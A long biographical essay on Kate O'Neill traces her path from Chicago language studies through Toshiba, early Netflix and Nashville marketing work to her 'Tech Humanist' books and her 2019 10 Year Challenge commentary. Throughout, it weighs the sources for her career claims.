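# Kate O'Neill: a professional biography, from early web work to KO Insights

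## Education and early web work: Chicago, Toshiba and Netflix

Kate O'Neill is an American author, speaker and consultant who advises business leaders on technology decisions and calls herself the "Tech Humanist". She runs KO Insights, an advisory firm, and has written six books. Her career started in language study, went through the first years of the commercial web, and led to advising companies on artificial intelligence.

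Most accounts of O'Neill's early jobs come from O'Neill herself, through interviews or biographies that her firm distributes. KO Insights' *Kate O'Neill, Speaker, Author, Tech Humanist* (2022) is an introduction for conference hosts to print and read aloud, and it includes Netflix and Toshiba among the highlights. KO Insights' *Event Planner Resources* has a shorter, current version that keeps Netflix and drops Toshiba. When a host reads such a text on stage, or a podcaster copies it into show notes, this repeats its claims without adding evidence for them. A better check than counting repetitions is whether her accounts agree with one another and with what other people have published about the same places and years.

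### A language student in Chicago

O'Neill grew up in the Chicago area. In a late 2024 podcast interview, Inspired Purpose Partners' *Human-Centric Tech Leadership With Kate O'Neill*, she traced her interests to the first grade, when she won two statewide competitions in Illinois. She entered a story about a lost horse in one for young authors and a game called Doggy in one for young programmers. Her mother ran a chamber of commerce that served five communities, and O'Neill remembered working the door at its evening receptions as a child, then going in to talk with the adults.

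O'Neill told Inspired Purpose Partners that she majored in German at university. She minored in Russian linguistics and also specialised in international studies. At the time, she thought success would mean working as an interpreter at the United Nations. In *From Universal Grammar to Universal Truth*, a KO Insights essay about the linguist Noam Chomsky, she recalled hearing him speak on her campus in 1993. She already knew his theory of universal grammar, which holds that all human languages share an inborn structure, but he spoke about politics that day and she could not follow the argument.

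Two accounts disagree about which university O'Neill attended. *VenturePeople* (2011), a profile by miltcapps on the business news site Venture Nashville, places her German, Russian and international studies at the University of Chicago. *Kate O'Neill*, her entry in the speaker directory SpeakerHub, lists a BA in German from the University of Illinois at Chicago, a separate institution, from 1991 to 1996. The University of Illinois at Chicago is almost certainly right. O'Neill told Inspired Purpose Partners that she was working in that university's Language Laboratory when the web arrived, and her biographies consistently place her first website there. The dates fit too, since miltcapps gave her age as 37 in October 2011, which would make her about 17 when she started in 1991. Most likely, somebody shortened the longer name.

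O'Neill did graduate work in linguistics and language development at San José State University in California, focusing on second-language acquisition (how people learn a language after their first). She calls this her "grad work" and does not claim a degree from it, and SpeakerHub lists only her BA. She does not say in these accounts when she studied there, but it was probably after she moved west, since her first job in California was in San José.

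### A website for the Language Laboratory

The Language Laboratory lent computer resources and other materials to language students. O'Neill was already using the text-only tools of the early internet, including the browser Lynx, which had not impressed her. Then an acquaintance in the university's computer department showed her a graphical browser, probably Mosaic, which programmers at the University of Illinois's Urbana-Champaign campus had released in 1993. It struck her that a page could hold images and formatting alongside text, and she saw a new way for people to communicate.

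She learned that any department could make a page and have the university's web host list it, and in 1994 she built one for the laboratory. She told Inspired Purpose Partners that she built it out of curiosity, but she also wanted to make it easier for students to find out what the laboratory offered. They had to visit and ask for a tour, and some never came because they did not know the laboratory was there for them. The site explained how to borrow resources and use the facility, so students could learn this before visiting.

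The claim about this website has grown over the years. In the interview, O'Neill described it as one of the first websites at the university. Word of Mouth Conversations, an interview site, called it "one of the first departmental websites". *About Kate O'Neill*, an author page from the bookseller Porchlight Books, calls it the first departmental website, and one of the two biographies on SpeakerHub credits her with the first website at the university. Her own story rules out that last version, because a central university host already existed when she made her page. The most modest wording is preferable.

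In 1994 people still compiled lists of new websites by hand, and the laboratory's page appeared on one of them. By O'Neill's account, this eventually led to a recruiting call from Toshiba.

### Toshiba and the intranet

O'Neill told Word of Mouth Conversations that Toshiba hired her in 1996. The job, in San José, involved technical writing and building an intranet, a private website for an organisation's staff.

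Intranets, which used web servers and browsers on a company's internal network, were new in the mid-1990s. Engineers could open a current document from any connected desk, where before they might have asked a colleague for a paper copy or searched a shared disk. O'Neill's intranet served a group of hardware developers, who stored their component documentation on it, and remote team members could read the same files.

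She had never built one before. She told Word of Mouth Conversations that she "sure as hell didn't know what" she was doing, and that teaching herself gave her the confidence to try anything else she wanted. When asked about her greatest gift, she named her ability to work things out on the fly and gave Toshiba as the example.

Accounts also differ on the scope of this first. O'Neill described it to Inspired Purpose Partners as the first intranet built at Toshiba, while the KO Insights version, "Toshiba America's first intranet", limits the claim to the company's American business. The site she describes building held documentation for one hardware group. These accounts can all be true, since a company's first intranet may well belong to a single team. But Toshiba was a very large company, and a new employee in San José was badly placed to know what engineers in Japan, or even in other American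 offices, were running on their own networks. The accounts that repeat the claim cite neither Toshiba nor a former colleague. O'Neill can fairly be credited with an early intranet for a Toshiba hardware group, with "first" treated as her own understanding of it.

Very little is on record about what came next. Drawing on her LinkedIn page, miltcapps listed Netflix, Cinebase, Toshiba, Thru-Put "and others" as employers for whom she worked as a technical writer and content manager. The list has no dates and doesn't show which title she held at which company. O'Neill has said that she reached Netflix "a few steps later" than Toshiba, and Cinebase and Thru-Put were probably among those steps.

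### Netflix, from 1999

At the end of the 1990s, Netflix was a small company that rented DVDs by post. Co-founder Reed Hastings approached Neil Hunt in 1998 about moving the engineering effort there, and Hunt joined in early 1999. In Internet History Podcast's *Neil Hunt on Netflix and the Story of Netflix Streaming* (2017), Hunt remembered "a very nascent business" with much still to work out.

O'Neill arrived at about the same time, though she has not given a month. Interviewed about her latest book on the SuperCreativity Podcast (*AI Decision-Making & The Future of Leadership*), she dated her memories of the company to 1999, 2000 and 2001. The episode notes for Behind the Brilliance's *Kate O'Neill on Navigating the Future of Technology Without Losing Our Humanity* (2026) list a discussion of cold emailing strangers to ask for opportunities, with caveats about "1999 vs. 2025". She may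 have got the job that way, but the notes do not confirm it. They also advertise an inside view of Netflix's "pivot from DVDs to streaming". Netflix did not launch streaming until 2007, so O'Neill, who was there around 2000, saw early research rather than the pivot itself.

She worked in content management, which means organising, storing and publishing a website's text and images so that staff can update and reuse them. Many websites of the period were collections of separate files written by hand, so changing a phrase that appeared on every page meant editing every page. The alternative was to store the text and images in a database and let software place them into templates. This helped a shop with a large film catalogue considerably, because each film needed a title, description, cast list, genre and picture of the box, and each of these might appear in several places on the site. Someone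 had to decide how to label and group all this material, and keep it correct.

That is what such a job would normally have involved at an online film shop; O'Neill's biographies give her title but not her duties. She comes closest to describing them on the SuperCreativity Podcast, where she recalled doing information architecture (arranging information so that people can find it), content management and content strategy before those fields had names. She thought they all required reconciling the way people sort things in their heads with the way machines sort them best, and a student of languages had some preparation for that.

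Some biographies, including the one at Porchlight Books, say she held the first content management role at Netflix. Others say she created it, as does her own Clubhouse profile, *Kate O'Neill*. The second version credits her with more initiative, since a manager can create a post and then hire someone to fill it. At such a young company, the two may have been the same in practice. No one from Netflix confirms either version in these accounts. Her claim to have been first is still easier to believe here than at Toshiba, because someone who takes a job at a small company usually knows whether anyone did it before.

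Aaron Back's *Scaling Technology to Address Human-Scale Problems with Kate O'Neill* (2021) includes a biography stating that she "helped implement innovative dynamic e-commerce practices that became industry standard" at Netflix. The biography does not specify which practices O'Neill worked on or whether other companies took them from Netflix. In web work of that time, a "dynamic" page was one that the server assembled from a database when a visitor requested it, while a static page was a finished file that stayed the same for everyone until somebody edited it. Dynamic pages let an online shop show which films were in stock or suggest different titles to different customers. A content manager would plausibly have contributed by supplying the descriptions and categories that such pages used. Online shops were generally moving to dynamic pages in those years, so "became industry standard" is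 weak evidence of her influence.

The most widely repeated claim is that O'Neill was one of Netflix's first 100 employees. It appears in the introduction that KO Insights gives to hosts, in TWiT's *Triangulation 392* (2019), and in Max Branstetter's podcast notes for *Episode #35*, among many other places. These sources repeat the claim without citing a staff list or a colleague's memory. O'Neill interviewed a Netflix veteran on her own programme, in The Tech Humanist Show's *Binging Netflix with Dr. Joel Mier* (2024), but the episode description introduces him as a former head of marketing and does not say that he worked with her.

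The claim fits Marty Cagan's account of the company's size. His book on product management, *Inspired*, has a chapter on early Netflix, *Profile*, in which he puts the staff at fewer than 20 in 1999. That figure is only a rough guide, because it looks low next to the 300,000 customers he mentions in the same passage. Even so, someone who joined in 1999 could easily have been among the first 100 employees, especially if she joined early in the year. She has named Netflix in public since at least 2011, in an industry where former colleagues could object, so her employment there is not in serious doubt, though her own account is the only source for her exact rank.

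Cagan's chapter could also cause confusion because it describes the work of a different Kate, Kate Arnold, who was a product manager at Netflix in the same period.

### What she took from Netflix

O'Neill has said much more about the company's leadership than about her own tasks there. Her most detailed story is about set-top boxes, which connect to a television and bring in programmes from outside. Around 2000 Netflix was tiny beside Blockbuster, the dominant video rental chain in the United States, and was struggling to win any market share. Hastings and his executives nevertheless put money into researching set-top boxes, she told the SuperCreativity Podcast, because they expected a new technology to replace the DVD by the time they had beaten Blockbuster. She admired their confidence in planning for the problems of success while it was still far off. Branstetter's notes on their conversation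 in New York also mention Hastings, Blockbuster and research spending, so she has told much the same story for years.

Because streaming succeeded, Netflix's decision to research it looks wiser now than it can have looked at the time. Plenty of companies of that era spent money on technologies that never arrived, and their former employees have less reason to talk about it. O'Neill observed the decision as a content manager, and her account gives no budget or date for the research. Her account is good evidence of what impressed her, but a history of Netflix's move into streaming would need other sources.

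She has also learned from poor leaders, and thinks they taught her more than good ones did. In the same interview she recalled a chief executive who grew tired of her advice and told her she seemed to think she could lead the company better than he did. She replied that she thought *he* could lead it better than he was. She did not name him or the company, so the exchange may be unrelated to Netflix.

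O'Neill wrote a book about the period, *Lessons from Los Gatos*, named after the Californian town where Netflix had its offices. KO Insights' *Books* describes it as a quick read on the company's early culture and on lessons she later used in starting her own businesses and advising others. When Netflix employees walked out over a Dave Chappelle comedy special that many of them considered harmful to transgender people, she wrote a preface to Skye's *What the Netflix/Chappelle Scandal Can Teach Us About Humanity in Tech*. There she acknowledged that she had long held up her time at Netflix as an example of strong leadership, but added that a company with greater influence has more reason to get its decisions right.

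It is unclear when she left. Her own recollections extend to 2001, and miltcapps reported in October 2011 that she had been in Nashville for nearly nine years, so she would have arrived around the end of 2002. She moved there to write songs. She had also lived in Portland at some point, according to her Clubhouse profile, possibly between leaving and arriving in Nashville.

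## Nashville, [meta]marketer and the founding of KO Insights

O'Neill moved to Nashville to write songs, and she doubted that her friends in Chicago, Portland and the San Francisco Bay Area would have understood any other reason. Eleanor Kennedy reported this in *Exit interview*, published in the Nashville Business Journal shortly before O'Neill left the city in 2015. *Strategist Kate O'Neill exits Nashville for New York City* (miltcapps, August 2015) put her stay at nearly 12 years. That implies she arrived in late 2003, some months later than the 2011 profile implies, so her arrival can only be dated to around 2003.

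She spent about a decade as a songwriter and publisher, doing business as Honey Bowtie Music, while also holding a series of technology jobs. Songwriters often set up their own publishing companies, which license songs and collect royalties, to keep the publisher's share as well as the writer's. Neither miltcapps nor Kennedy named a song of hers or an artist who recorded one, so it is hard to tell how much of her income came from music.

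### HCA, Sitening and Magazines.com

She worked at HCA, the Nashville hospital company. Her LinkedIn page listed her title as "Senior Business Analyst & Search Monkey", and Kennedy described the work as building technology systems. She also worked for Sitening, a search-marketing company that later became Raven, and for Magazines.com, which sold subscriptions online. The profiles give no dates for these jobs. Magazines.com probably came shortly before she started her own firm, because her biography at the firm described Magazines.com as the place where her interest in "experience optimization" came to a head.

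Two terms from this work recur throughout her career. Web analytics means measuring what visitors do on a website, such as which pages they open and at which step they abandon an order, to learn what works. Experience optimisation means improving a website by testing versions of its pages on real visitors and keeping the versions that perform better.

In an invented example, a subscription shop suspects that customers overlook its order button because text crowds it. A designer makes a second version of the page with more white space around the button. Software randomly assigns each new visitor to one version until 5,000 people have seen each. The old page brings in 200 orders and the new one 240. The conversion rate, the share of visitors who do what the site's owner wants, is 4% for the old page and 4.8% for the new one. The shop can call this a 20% increase, although it amounts to one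 extra order for every 125 visitors.

Software assigned the visitors at random, so the two groups should be alike apart from the page they saw, but their orders could still differ by chance. If the pages were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up in about one test in twenty, so the shop has fair evidence for the new page but not proof. With a tenth of the visitors, the same 20% increase would be 24 orders against 20, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

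O'Neill's most specific claim about her work at Magazines.com is that she and her team raised conversion rates by 40% from one year to the next. The Next Web's *How [meta]marketer turns 10 pixels of white space into double-digit conversions* (2011) quotes the claim from her firm's biography of her. Unlike a page test, a comparison between two years also includes the effects of other changes, such as new prices, different advertising or a different kind of visitor. Her team may well have caused most of the rise, but the figure alone is not enough to establish that.

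### [meta]marketer in 2011

O'Neill started [meta]marketer in early 2009. According to The Next Web, Nashville suited the business because it had plenty of potential clients and no direct competitor. She wanted medium-sized and large clients whose customers did something measurable online, such as clicking through to an offer or buying a product.

When miltcapps interviewed O'Neill in October 2011, the firm had four full-time staff and annual billings under $1 million. Its clients included her former employer HCA, the email-marketing company Emma, the Grand Ole Opry's website Opry.com, the distribution company Ingram and the security software maker Symantec. O'Neill supplied these details herself, but she had little reason to invent such modest billings. She was still working out where to take the business and had joined Catalyst, a local programme for entrepreneurs, to help her decide.

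Her current biography, KO Insights' *About Kate O'Neill, CSP®*, calls the firm "one of the earliest digital strategy and analytics agencies", while one on SpeakerHub calls it simply a "digital strategy and analytics firm". The firm's date counts against the bolder wording, because by 2009 this was an established trade, if a young one. Google had offered free web analytics since 2005 and a free page-testing tool since 2007, and consultants such as Bryan and Jeffrey Eisenberg had been selling advice on conversion rates since around the turn of the century. The Next Web's narrower description, of a firm without a direct rival in Nashville, is much easier to accept.

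### Data and empathy

For its showpiece, the firm moved one element of a client's page to leave 10 pixels of white space, a few millimetres on most screens, and reported a double-digit percentage increase in conversions. The Next Web repeated the story from the firm's blog without giving the client's name, the number of visitors or the original conversion rate. Without those two figures, readers cannot judge how impressive the increase was.

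O'Neill described herself to the reporter as a "data junkie" who was just as keen on content. Analytics can show that half the visitors leave at the delivery form, but somebody still has to work out why and think of a change worth testing. For this she relied on empathy, by which she meant understanding what the customer had come to do and what might be getting in the way. When data and instinct disagreed, she held that data must "always trump your gut", although gut feeling must remain free to challenge the data by prompting a new test.

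She also warned clients against chasing a single number. In an article for the marketing site CMO.com, she argued that the goal was a better customer experience rather than conversion as such, because "metrics represent people". She told The Next Web that a surge in traffic that lowers the conversion rate is not necessarily bad. A site that goes from 10,000 visitors at 4% to 20,000 at 3%, for instance, gets 600 orders instead of 400. She was also wary of search engine optimisation, the work of getting pages to rank higher in search results. Her firm did it, but she thought many clients who requested it did not know what they were asking for.

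The firm's staff wrote down a set of shared values. One of them, O'Neill told Inspired Purpose Partners years later, was "speak truth to power but confront with compassion". She reasoned that people in authority are often insecure and listen better to someone who seems to understand them.

On 15 October 2011 she made her case at BarCamp Nashville, an informal conference where members of the local technology community gave the talks. Her audience included people who loved what she called the "geeky land of analytics", and she spoke about their quarrel with creative staff, who feared that optimisation data would hamper their imagination. She argued that the two sides could "make peace" if both put the customer's experience first. miltcapps gathered that she thought Nashville was a good place for this because its songwriters had taught the whole business community to collaborate. Professionals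 there who admired each other's work would readily suggest writing something together.

Page testing partly supports her view, because a test can only compare versions that somebody has already imagined, and an analyst with no writers or designers soon runs out of things to test. But the creative staff had a point too. Adding 10 pixels of white space is easier to test than a wholly new idea, so a company that trusts only test results may drift towards small adjustments. Putting the customer first gives the two sides a common aim, but they would still have to argue over how bold the next test should be.

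O'Neill had a more serious worry about marketing itself. In *Kate O'Neill, Speaker, Strategist + Author*, a Word of Mouth interview given after she left Nashville, she called it "a field driven by manipulation", in which people wield power for profit. Her answer, which she admitted was "a dicey proposition", was to make money by relying on empathy and her moral compass. This meant finding out what customers want, then looking for where it overlaps with the business's goals.

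It is dicey partly because a page test does not show whether a change helps customers or tricks them. A clearer order form may raise sales, but so may a false warning that only two copies are left, and the test results look the same. Empathy does not rule out trickery, since a good manipulator also understands what people feel, so marketers have to rely mostly on the moral compass. O'Neill gave businesses a commercial reason to follow it, saying that a disciplined focus on customers leads to greater profits, but she presented this as a belief drawn from experience and gave no figures.

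### From agency to KO Insights

The best source for the end of [meta]marketer is KO Insights' essay *The Meaningfulness Manifesto*, which O'Neill wrote around mid-2015. In it she dated the founding of KO Insights to early 2014, after five years of running the agency. The speaker page for WordCamp Nashville 2014, a conference about WordPress publishing software, is consistent with this. It lists her as principal of KO Insights and "former founder" of [meta]marketer. The agency's last day is not on record. Her phrase "the end of my last company" suggests that she closed it rather than sold it, but she did not describe how it was wound up or what became of the staff and clients.

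She was more open about the reason, writing that her "personal journey through loss and grief" had spurred the company's end. She did not identify the loss in the essay, but she has since spoken on Behind the Brilliance about the deaths of her father and her first husband within a decade, and she published a memoir of grief in March 2015. She also had professional reasons. She thought enough people were already talking about internet marketing and search rankings, and that companies too often used their new data to make advertising "more persistent and creepy". She wanted to work on what she called meaning, which in marketing came down to understanding customers' needs and motives.

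The agency had a small staff and sold analysis and testing. KO Insights was a solo consultancy when Kennedy wrote about it, and O'Neill divided her time between research, speaking, workshops and advice. She preferred to call her clients partners. Speaking engagements often set the direction of her research. When CIVSA, an association for people who run campus visits at colleges, booked her for its national conference, neither side knew what the subject would be. She wrote a talk called "The Meaning of Place", about how a place's culture and identity shape people's experience of it, and by 2015 she planned to turn the work into a book.

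The break was less complete than the essay suggests. In its first year and a half, KO Insights differed from the agency more in how O'Neill worked than in the expertise she used. She was still helping marketing departments use behavioural data to reach the right customer at the right time. The author's note to her memoir, on the bookselling site Tertulia, describes KO Insights as offering "training and guidance for customer-centric strategic marketing", a description that would largely have fit [meta]marketer too.

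### A newspaper column and an undated award

Around this time O'Neill wrote a fortnightly business column on meaning and marketing for The Tennessean, Nashville's daily newspaper, according to her biography on ExpertFile, a directory of experts. In April 2014, a few months into the new business, she used it to argue against the idea of work-life balance. She mentioned experiences "of seismic magnitude" that had made her re-examine her purpose and priorities, and said her work had gained depth as the two came into line, according to the extract in KO Insights' *Why 'work-life balance' doesn't work*. In another column, on tact in using technology, she warned that highly personalised content was a huge opportunity for marketers but could also be a "massive trap", according to KO Insights.

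Her biographies also list several awards, most prominently "Technology Entrepreneur of the Year". ExpertFile, Porchlight Books and KO Insights all include it without a year or the name of whoever gave it. The Inspired Purpose Partners host mistakenly introduced her as "Technology and Entrepreneur of the Year". The Porchlight biography describes her as an advocate for Nashville's technology industry, so she probably won the award while she lived there.

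The Nashville Technology Council, a trade association that holds an annual awards night, is an obvious candidate for the giver of O'Neill's better-known title, for technology entrepreneurship. The council had a prize called Social Media Strategist of the Year, which is also on her list of titles. *Nashville Technology Council 2013 Awards* (miltcapps, 2014) names Aaron Clifford of HCA as that year's winner, but O'Neill may have won it in a different year. However, the council's 2014 awards had no category for technology entrepreneurs, and nothing else connects the entrepreneur title to the council. The title's date and giver remain unconfirmed.

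### Leaving for New York

Independent evidence supports O'Neill's standing in the Nashville technology community. miltcapps (2015), in *Legacies & Leadership*, listed her among the eight members of the Technology Council's executive committee. The council had 351 member companies. Its board had 41 members, many of them senior executives at companies such as HCA, Dollar General and Bridgestone. She was still on the board that August, when she confirmed she was moving to Manhattan.

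She told Kennedy that her consulting business had opportunities in New York that were hard to close and carry forward from a distance. She said she was not giving up on Nashville and would return for consulting work and for the organisations she belonged to. When she first arrived, she said, only a few people with experience of larger technology centres had believed that the city could become one. Now many more shared the idea, which she said was "not all hype", and some were bringing in or creating what the city lacked.

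O'Neill planned to continue KO Insights in New York, where she already had clients. She told miltcapps that she would help companies build "more effective and meaningful relationships with customers", using data to test the elements of a campaign and learn something they could build on. She also hoped to apply the ideas from her CIVSA talk beyond the college campus by working with civic organisations on place-making, which means planning public places around the people who use them.

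## How she became the "Tech Humanist": books and broadcasts, 2015 to 2021

O'Neill put her ideas about place into a book, *Pixels and Place*, published in June 2016, less than a year after she confirmed her move to New York. It was the first of her several books on technology, and over the next five years she became known less as a marketing specialist and more as the "Tech Humanist".

O'Neill's memoir, *Surviving Death*, came first. Its subtitle is "What Loss Taught Me About Love, Joy, and Meaning", according to ThriftBooks' *Most Popular Books*. In her marketing work, meaning had been about customers' needs and motives, but in the memoir it was something a person might learn from grief. She later argued that one idea covers both.

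### *Pixels and Place*

O'Neill in effect published *Pixels and Place* herself, through KO Insights. In it, she asks how organisations should design people's experiences now that phones, location data and connected devices have blurred the line between online and offline. She argues that people join the two worlds, leaving a trail of data as they move about, so a business should plan for both together and respect the people behind the data.

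In a later keynote, *Tech Humanism*, she gave the example of a smart thermostat, which hangs on a wall but also sends its settings to a central server. An algorithm combines them with settings from other homes and uses the result to adjust everyone's heating, so one household's data can change the temperature in another's home.

In the book she wrote that "analytics are people," a stronger version of what she had told clients at [meta]marketer. According to O'Neill's *Pixels and Place Book Guide* (2025), she drew two rules from this idea, that businesses should respect customers' time by making relevant offers and respect their privacy by being discreet. The rules can conflict, because a shop has to know a good deal about people to make them relevant offers. In the keynote, O'Neill mentioned shoe ads that had followed shoppers around the internet for six months. The advertiser knew what its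 customers had looked at but was not discreet about it.

### Where the label came from

The publisher's description of *Pixels and Place* already calls O'Neill a "tech humanist", but only after "digital marketing expert". The surviving copy of the description is in the 2025 guide, so someone could have added the phrase later, but a firm updating the text would be unlikely to leave marketing first. In an undated ConveyUX conference biography, she described herself as a "tech humanist and cultural strategist". "Tech humanist" probably began around 2016 as one of several descriptions of her.

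Around 2017 O'Neill published a blog post titled "The Tech Humanist Manifesto". In an endorsement on KO Insights' *Tech Humanist* page, Gary Matsushita, a vice president of the Computer History Museum in California, wrote that when he read the post, he thought she should write a book on the subject. He added that her ideas had influenced the museum's plans for what to present and debate. Endorsements are rarely critical, but Matsushita did describe an effect on an institution. O'Neill's book *Tech Humanist* followed in September 2018, again published by KO Insights, and by April 2019 TWiT was introducing her as "The Tech Humanist".

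Other people have used the phrase too. Pocket's *Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself*, a sceptical essay, applies "tech humanists" to industry insiders who had begun to warn about the harms of smartphones and social media. O'Neill aims the phrase more at the companies that buy and use technology. In her book, a tech humanist is a business leader who looks beyond the profit-and-loss statement to what a company's technology does to people.

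She traces the attitude to her years on technology teams. In a 2021 interview, Pondering AI's *Humanity at Scale with Kate O'Neill*, she remembered being the "pain-in-the-butt member of the team" who kept asking about the person using the product. She said colleagues found this a nuisance at the time but appreciated it in the end.

The most substantial outside account of her humanism is in *Tech Agnostic* by Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard (Epstein, 2024). He presents her as a humanist in the nonreligious sense too, someone who was raised Catholic, lost her faith and went on looking for values she could believe in without it. He sees a parallel between the two kinds of humanism, because she holds that people create technology just as humanists hold that people created religion. Her own book starts from a broader belief that religious and nonreligious executives could both accept,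 that human life is valuable, which she said was not a "religious affiliation".

### Human experience and what matters

Businesses talk about customer experience, software designers about user experience and hospitals about patient experience. O'Neill uses "human experience" to cover all of these, as parts of one person's life. She told Pondering AI that the narrower terms are useful for designing transactions, where the aim is to provide the right information and remove obstacles, but leave out what people bring with them.

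Her example was the map on a hospital's website. A designer who thinks about the transaction will make sure that visitors can find the right building, but one who thinks about the person will remember that many of them are coming to see a loved one who is ill, and may be too upset to take in a complicated map. Good customer-experience designers would probably think of this too, so the new term does not give them a new technique. It is more useful across departments, because the same visitor may also be a patient, an employee or the person paying the bill.

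She puts value before profit for a similar reason. A company can see from its profit that it took in more than it spent, but not whether customers were glad to pay or would come back. She thinks companies that solve real problems for people generally make money too. This is plausible for a shop with competitors, but less so for a company whose customers have nowhere else to go.

To find out what people value, O'Neill starts from meaning, a subject she says has fascinated her since she was seven or eight. While teaching herself Spanish and French, she noticed that a book stayed the same object whatever people called it. She now uses "meaning" to cover what a word refers to, whether information is relevant, what a company is for, and why anyone is here. In her view, these are all questions about what matters, so innovation means working out "what is going to matter".

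In the keynote she illustrated this with one of her first projects as content manager at Netflix. The company's database allowed each film only one genre, so a film could be a comedy or a romance but not a romantic comedy, which annoyed her as a fan of the genre. She and the database team redesigned it so that films could have several genres and genres could have subgenres. She believes that Netflix's later, very specific categories, which software derives from viewers' habits, would have been impossible without this work. The change was sensible, but her claim is too strong, because any large film catalogue would soon have needed multiple genres and somebody else would have added them.

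"What matters" works well as a prompt in a meeting, but it helps less when people disagree, because a film studio, a viewer and a shareholder may each sincerely give a different answer.

### *Tech Humanist*

O'Neill told Pondering AI that *Pixels and Place* had left her wondering who was designing the connected world and what they owed to the people in it. She concluded that businesses create most of the experiences people have, often for profit, so in *Tech Humanist* she asked how to align the profit motive with good human outcomes.

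O'Neill's *Tech Humanist Book Guide* (2025) quotes her as saying, "The future of humanity depends not on benevolent robots but on benevolent businesses." In her keynote, she argues that business data mostly describes what people do and want, and that technology usually reaches a mass market because it serves some business objective. She concludes that if companies choose objectives that are also good for people, and use technology to pursue them, the human benefits will grow along with the business. To do this, she says, a company must first be clear about its purpose.

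O'Neill thinks tech humanism is urgent because people build their assumptions into software and automation spreads them, so people need to check those assumptions first. Epstein quotes her definition of tech humanism, which begins with "recognizing that we encode ourselves into machines".

Her favourite cautionary example was Amazon Go, a grocery shop without tills, which she used to argue that "experience at scale is culture." Cameras and sensors recorded what each customer took, and the system charged it to the customer's phone. Because the system billed whoever lifted an item, the app told shoppers not to take anything off the shelf for anyone else. O'Neill asked audiences on several continents whether they had ever taken something off a shelf for a stranger, and nearly all of them had. She then asked how long it would take, if Amazon spread the format to thousands of shops, for people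 to stop helping each other there, and then elsewhere.

She predicted that this would become the dominant way of shopping, but it didn't. Amazon never opened anything like the 2,000 shops she mentioned, and in 2024 it removed the system from its larger Fresh supermarkets in the United States. Her fear that shoppers would lose the habit of helping was always speculative, as she half admitted. But she was right that the design was flawed, because a rule that made sense to engineers would have discouraged shoppers from helping each other, and it was better to notice this before the shops spread.

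The book's argument is conditional, and it is weakest for businesses that make money precisely because their goals and their users' interests differ. O'Neill gave an example herself when she told Pondering AI that social media algorithms favour outrage because angry people stay engaged. A leader who wants to change such a company has to give up revenue, at least for a while, and competitors may not follow. But O'Neill did not rely on goodwill alone, and said in the same interview that the rules on facial recognition did not have "nearly enough teeth".

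### The 10 Year Challenge

In January 2019 millions of people on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter posted a photograph of themselves from about ten years earlier beside a new one. On 12 January, a date preserved by Brunel University's *Facebook ten year challenge*, O'Neill tweeted that ten years ago she would probably have joined in. Now, she wrote, she "ponders how all this data could be mined to train facial recognition algorithms" on ageing. More than 20,000 people liked the tweet, according to The Journal's *Is there a dark side to the 10-Year Challenge meme?*

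Many people replied that Facebook already had their photographs, and O'Neill answered them in an article for WIRED. Software learns to recognise ageing from many pairs of pictures, each showing the same person a known number of years apart. Profile pictures are a poor source of such pairs because people often upload old photographs, and the upload date does not show when a picture was taken. CTV News' *Tech writer suggests '10 Year Challenge' may be collecting data* (2019) quotes her as saying that the challenge, by contrast, offered a "clean, simple, helpfully labeled set of then-and-now photos".

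She listed good, mundane and bad uses for such software. It might help police identify a child who had been missing for years, help advertisers target an age group, or let an insurer charge more to people who seemed to be ageing fast. CBS News' *Is the "10 Year Challenge" on Facebook a privacy scheme* noted that there was no evidence of insurers doing this. It also reported that the challenge drew 5.2 million engagements on Facebook in three days, and quoted Amy Webb, a professor at New York University's business school, who called the challenge "a perfect storm for machine learning".

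Facebook responded on 16 January that users had started the meme, that the photographs were already on its site and that "Facebook gains nothing from this meme". It added that users could turn off facial recognition. Robert Hackett of Fortune disagreed in part, pointing out in *Challenging Facebook's '#10YearChallenge'* (2019) that many older people were probably uploading pictures of themselves that Facebook had never had.

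Slate, The New York Times and NPR all covered the question within about a week of the WIRED article. The sharpest reply came from Alexis Madrigal in The Atlantic, reprinted in Qatar Tribune as *Go Ahead Post Photo Of Yourself From 10 Years Ago*. He wrote that Facebook had already held 15 billion photographs ten years earlier, along with the tags and dates that users had added. It "almost certainly" already had software that could follow a face through time, so withholding the two pictures would achieve nothing. Search Engine Journal's *Yes, Facebook's '10 Year Challenge' WAS Just a Harmless Meme* also defended the meme, but called Facebook's technology anything but harmless.

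Madrigal had the stronger argument about Facebook, because a company with billions of photographs can tolerate many wrong dates. O'Neill's point is stronger for outsiders, who could have searched for the hashtag and collected labelled pairs for free. She made much the same point in Marketplace's *Could a meme be helping facial recognition software?* (2019), expressing concern about hackers and other "untoward" collectors. She explained that platforms sometimes strip the original date from a photograph, and that the challenge supplied it again.

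She also told Marketplace that "in no way did I ever mean to suggest" that Facebook had started the trend. This is fair, because she had presented the idea as speculation and allowed that a third party might be responsible. However, her article mentioned Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that harvested millions of Facebook users' data through a quiz, and readers could easily infer that Facebook was behind the trend. Andy O'Donoghue, a technology commentator, told The Journal that the photographs would be useful to developers but that the evidence for a plot was at best "a dotted line".

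Within weeks, better evidence for her wider concern emerged in reports that IBM had trained facial recognition on Flickr users' photographs without their knowledge. When she appeared on TWiT that April, the programme also discussed these reports. In legal scholarship, *Consent, Appropriation by Manipulation, and the 10-Year Challenge* (Slobom, 2020) used her article as a starting point for an argument about biometric privacy.

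O'Neill returned to the subject in 2026, when people were uploading photographs for ChatGPT to turn into caricatures. In KO Insights' *When Training Data Becomes Targeting Data* (2026), she wrote that her original concern had been "pattern recognition" rather than paranoia, and that people were now known to be training the algorithms. That is true of online photographs in general, but she offered no evidence that anyone had trained a system on the 10 Year Challenge, so her original question remains open.

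Her advice changed more than her view of the problem. In 2019 she told Marketplace that people had to safeguard their own data, the part of her argument most vulnerable to Madrigal's objection. By 2026 she was also asking for systems that obtain meaningful consent and for limits on what governments and companies may do with the results.

### The United Nations, a climate panel and a show

Branstetter wrote in his notes on his 2019 interview with O'Neill that she went viral and spoke at the United Nations "in back-to-back months". She spoke there at the Activate Impact Summit for future leaders, run by 1 Million for 1 Billion, a non-profit that works with young people. She was therefore a charity's guest, though "speaking at the UN" can easily suggest something grander. A speakers' agency profile also credits her with a panel at COP25, the UN climate conference of December 2019, but doesn't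 make clear whether she moderated it or sat on it.

In 2020 Thinkers50, which ranks management thinkers every two years and gives awards for their ideas, put her on its Radar list of people to watch. This was the first of several honours she received from Thinkers50.

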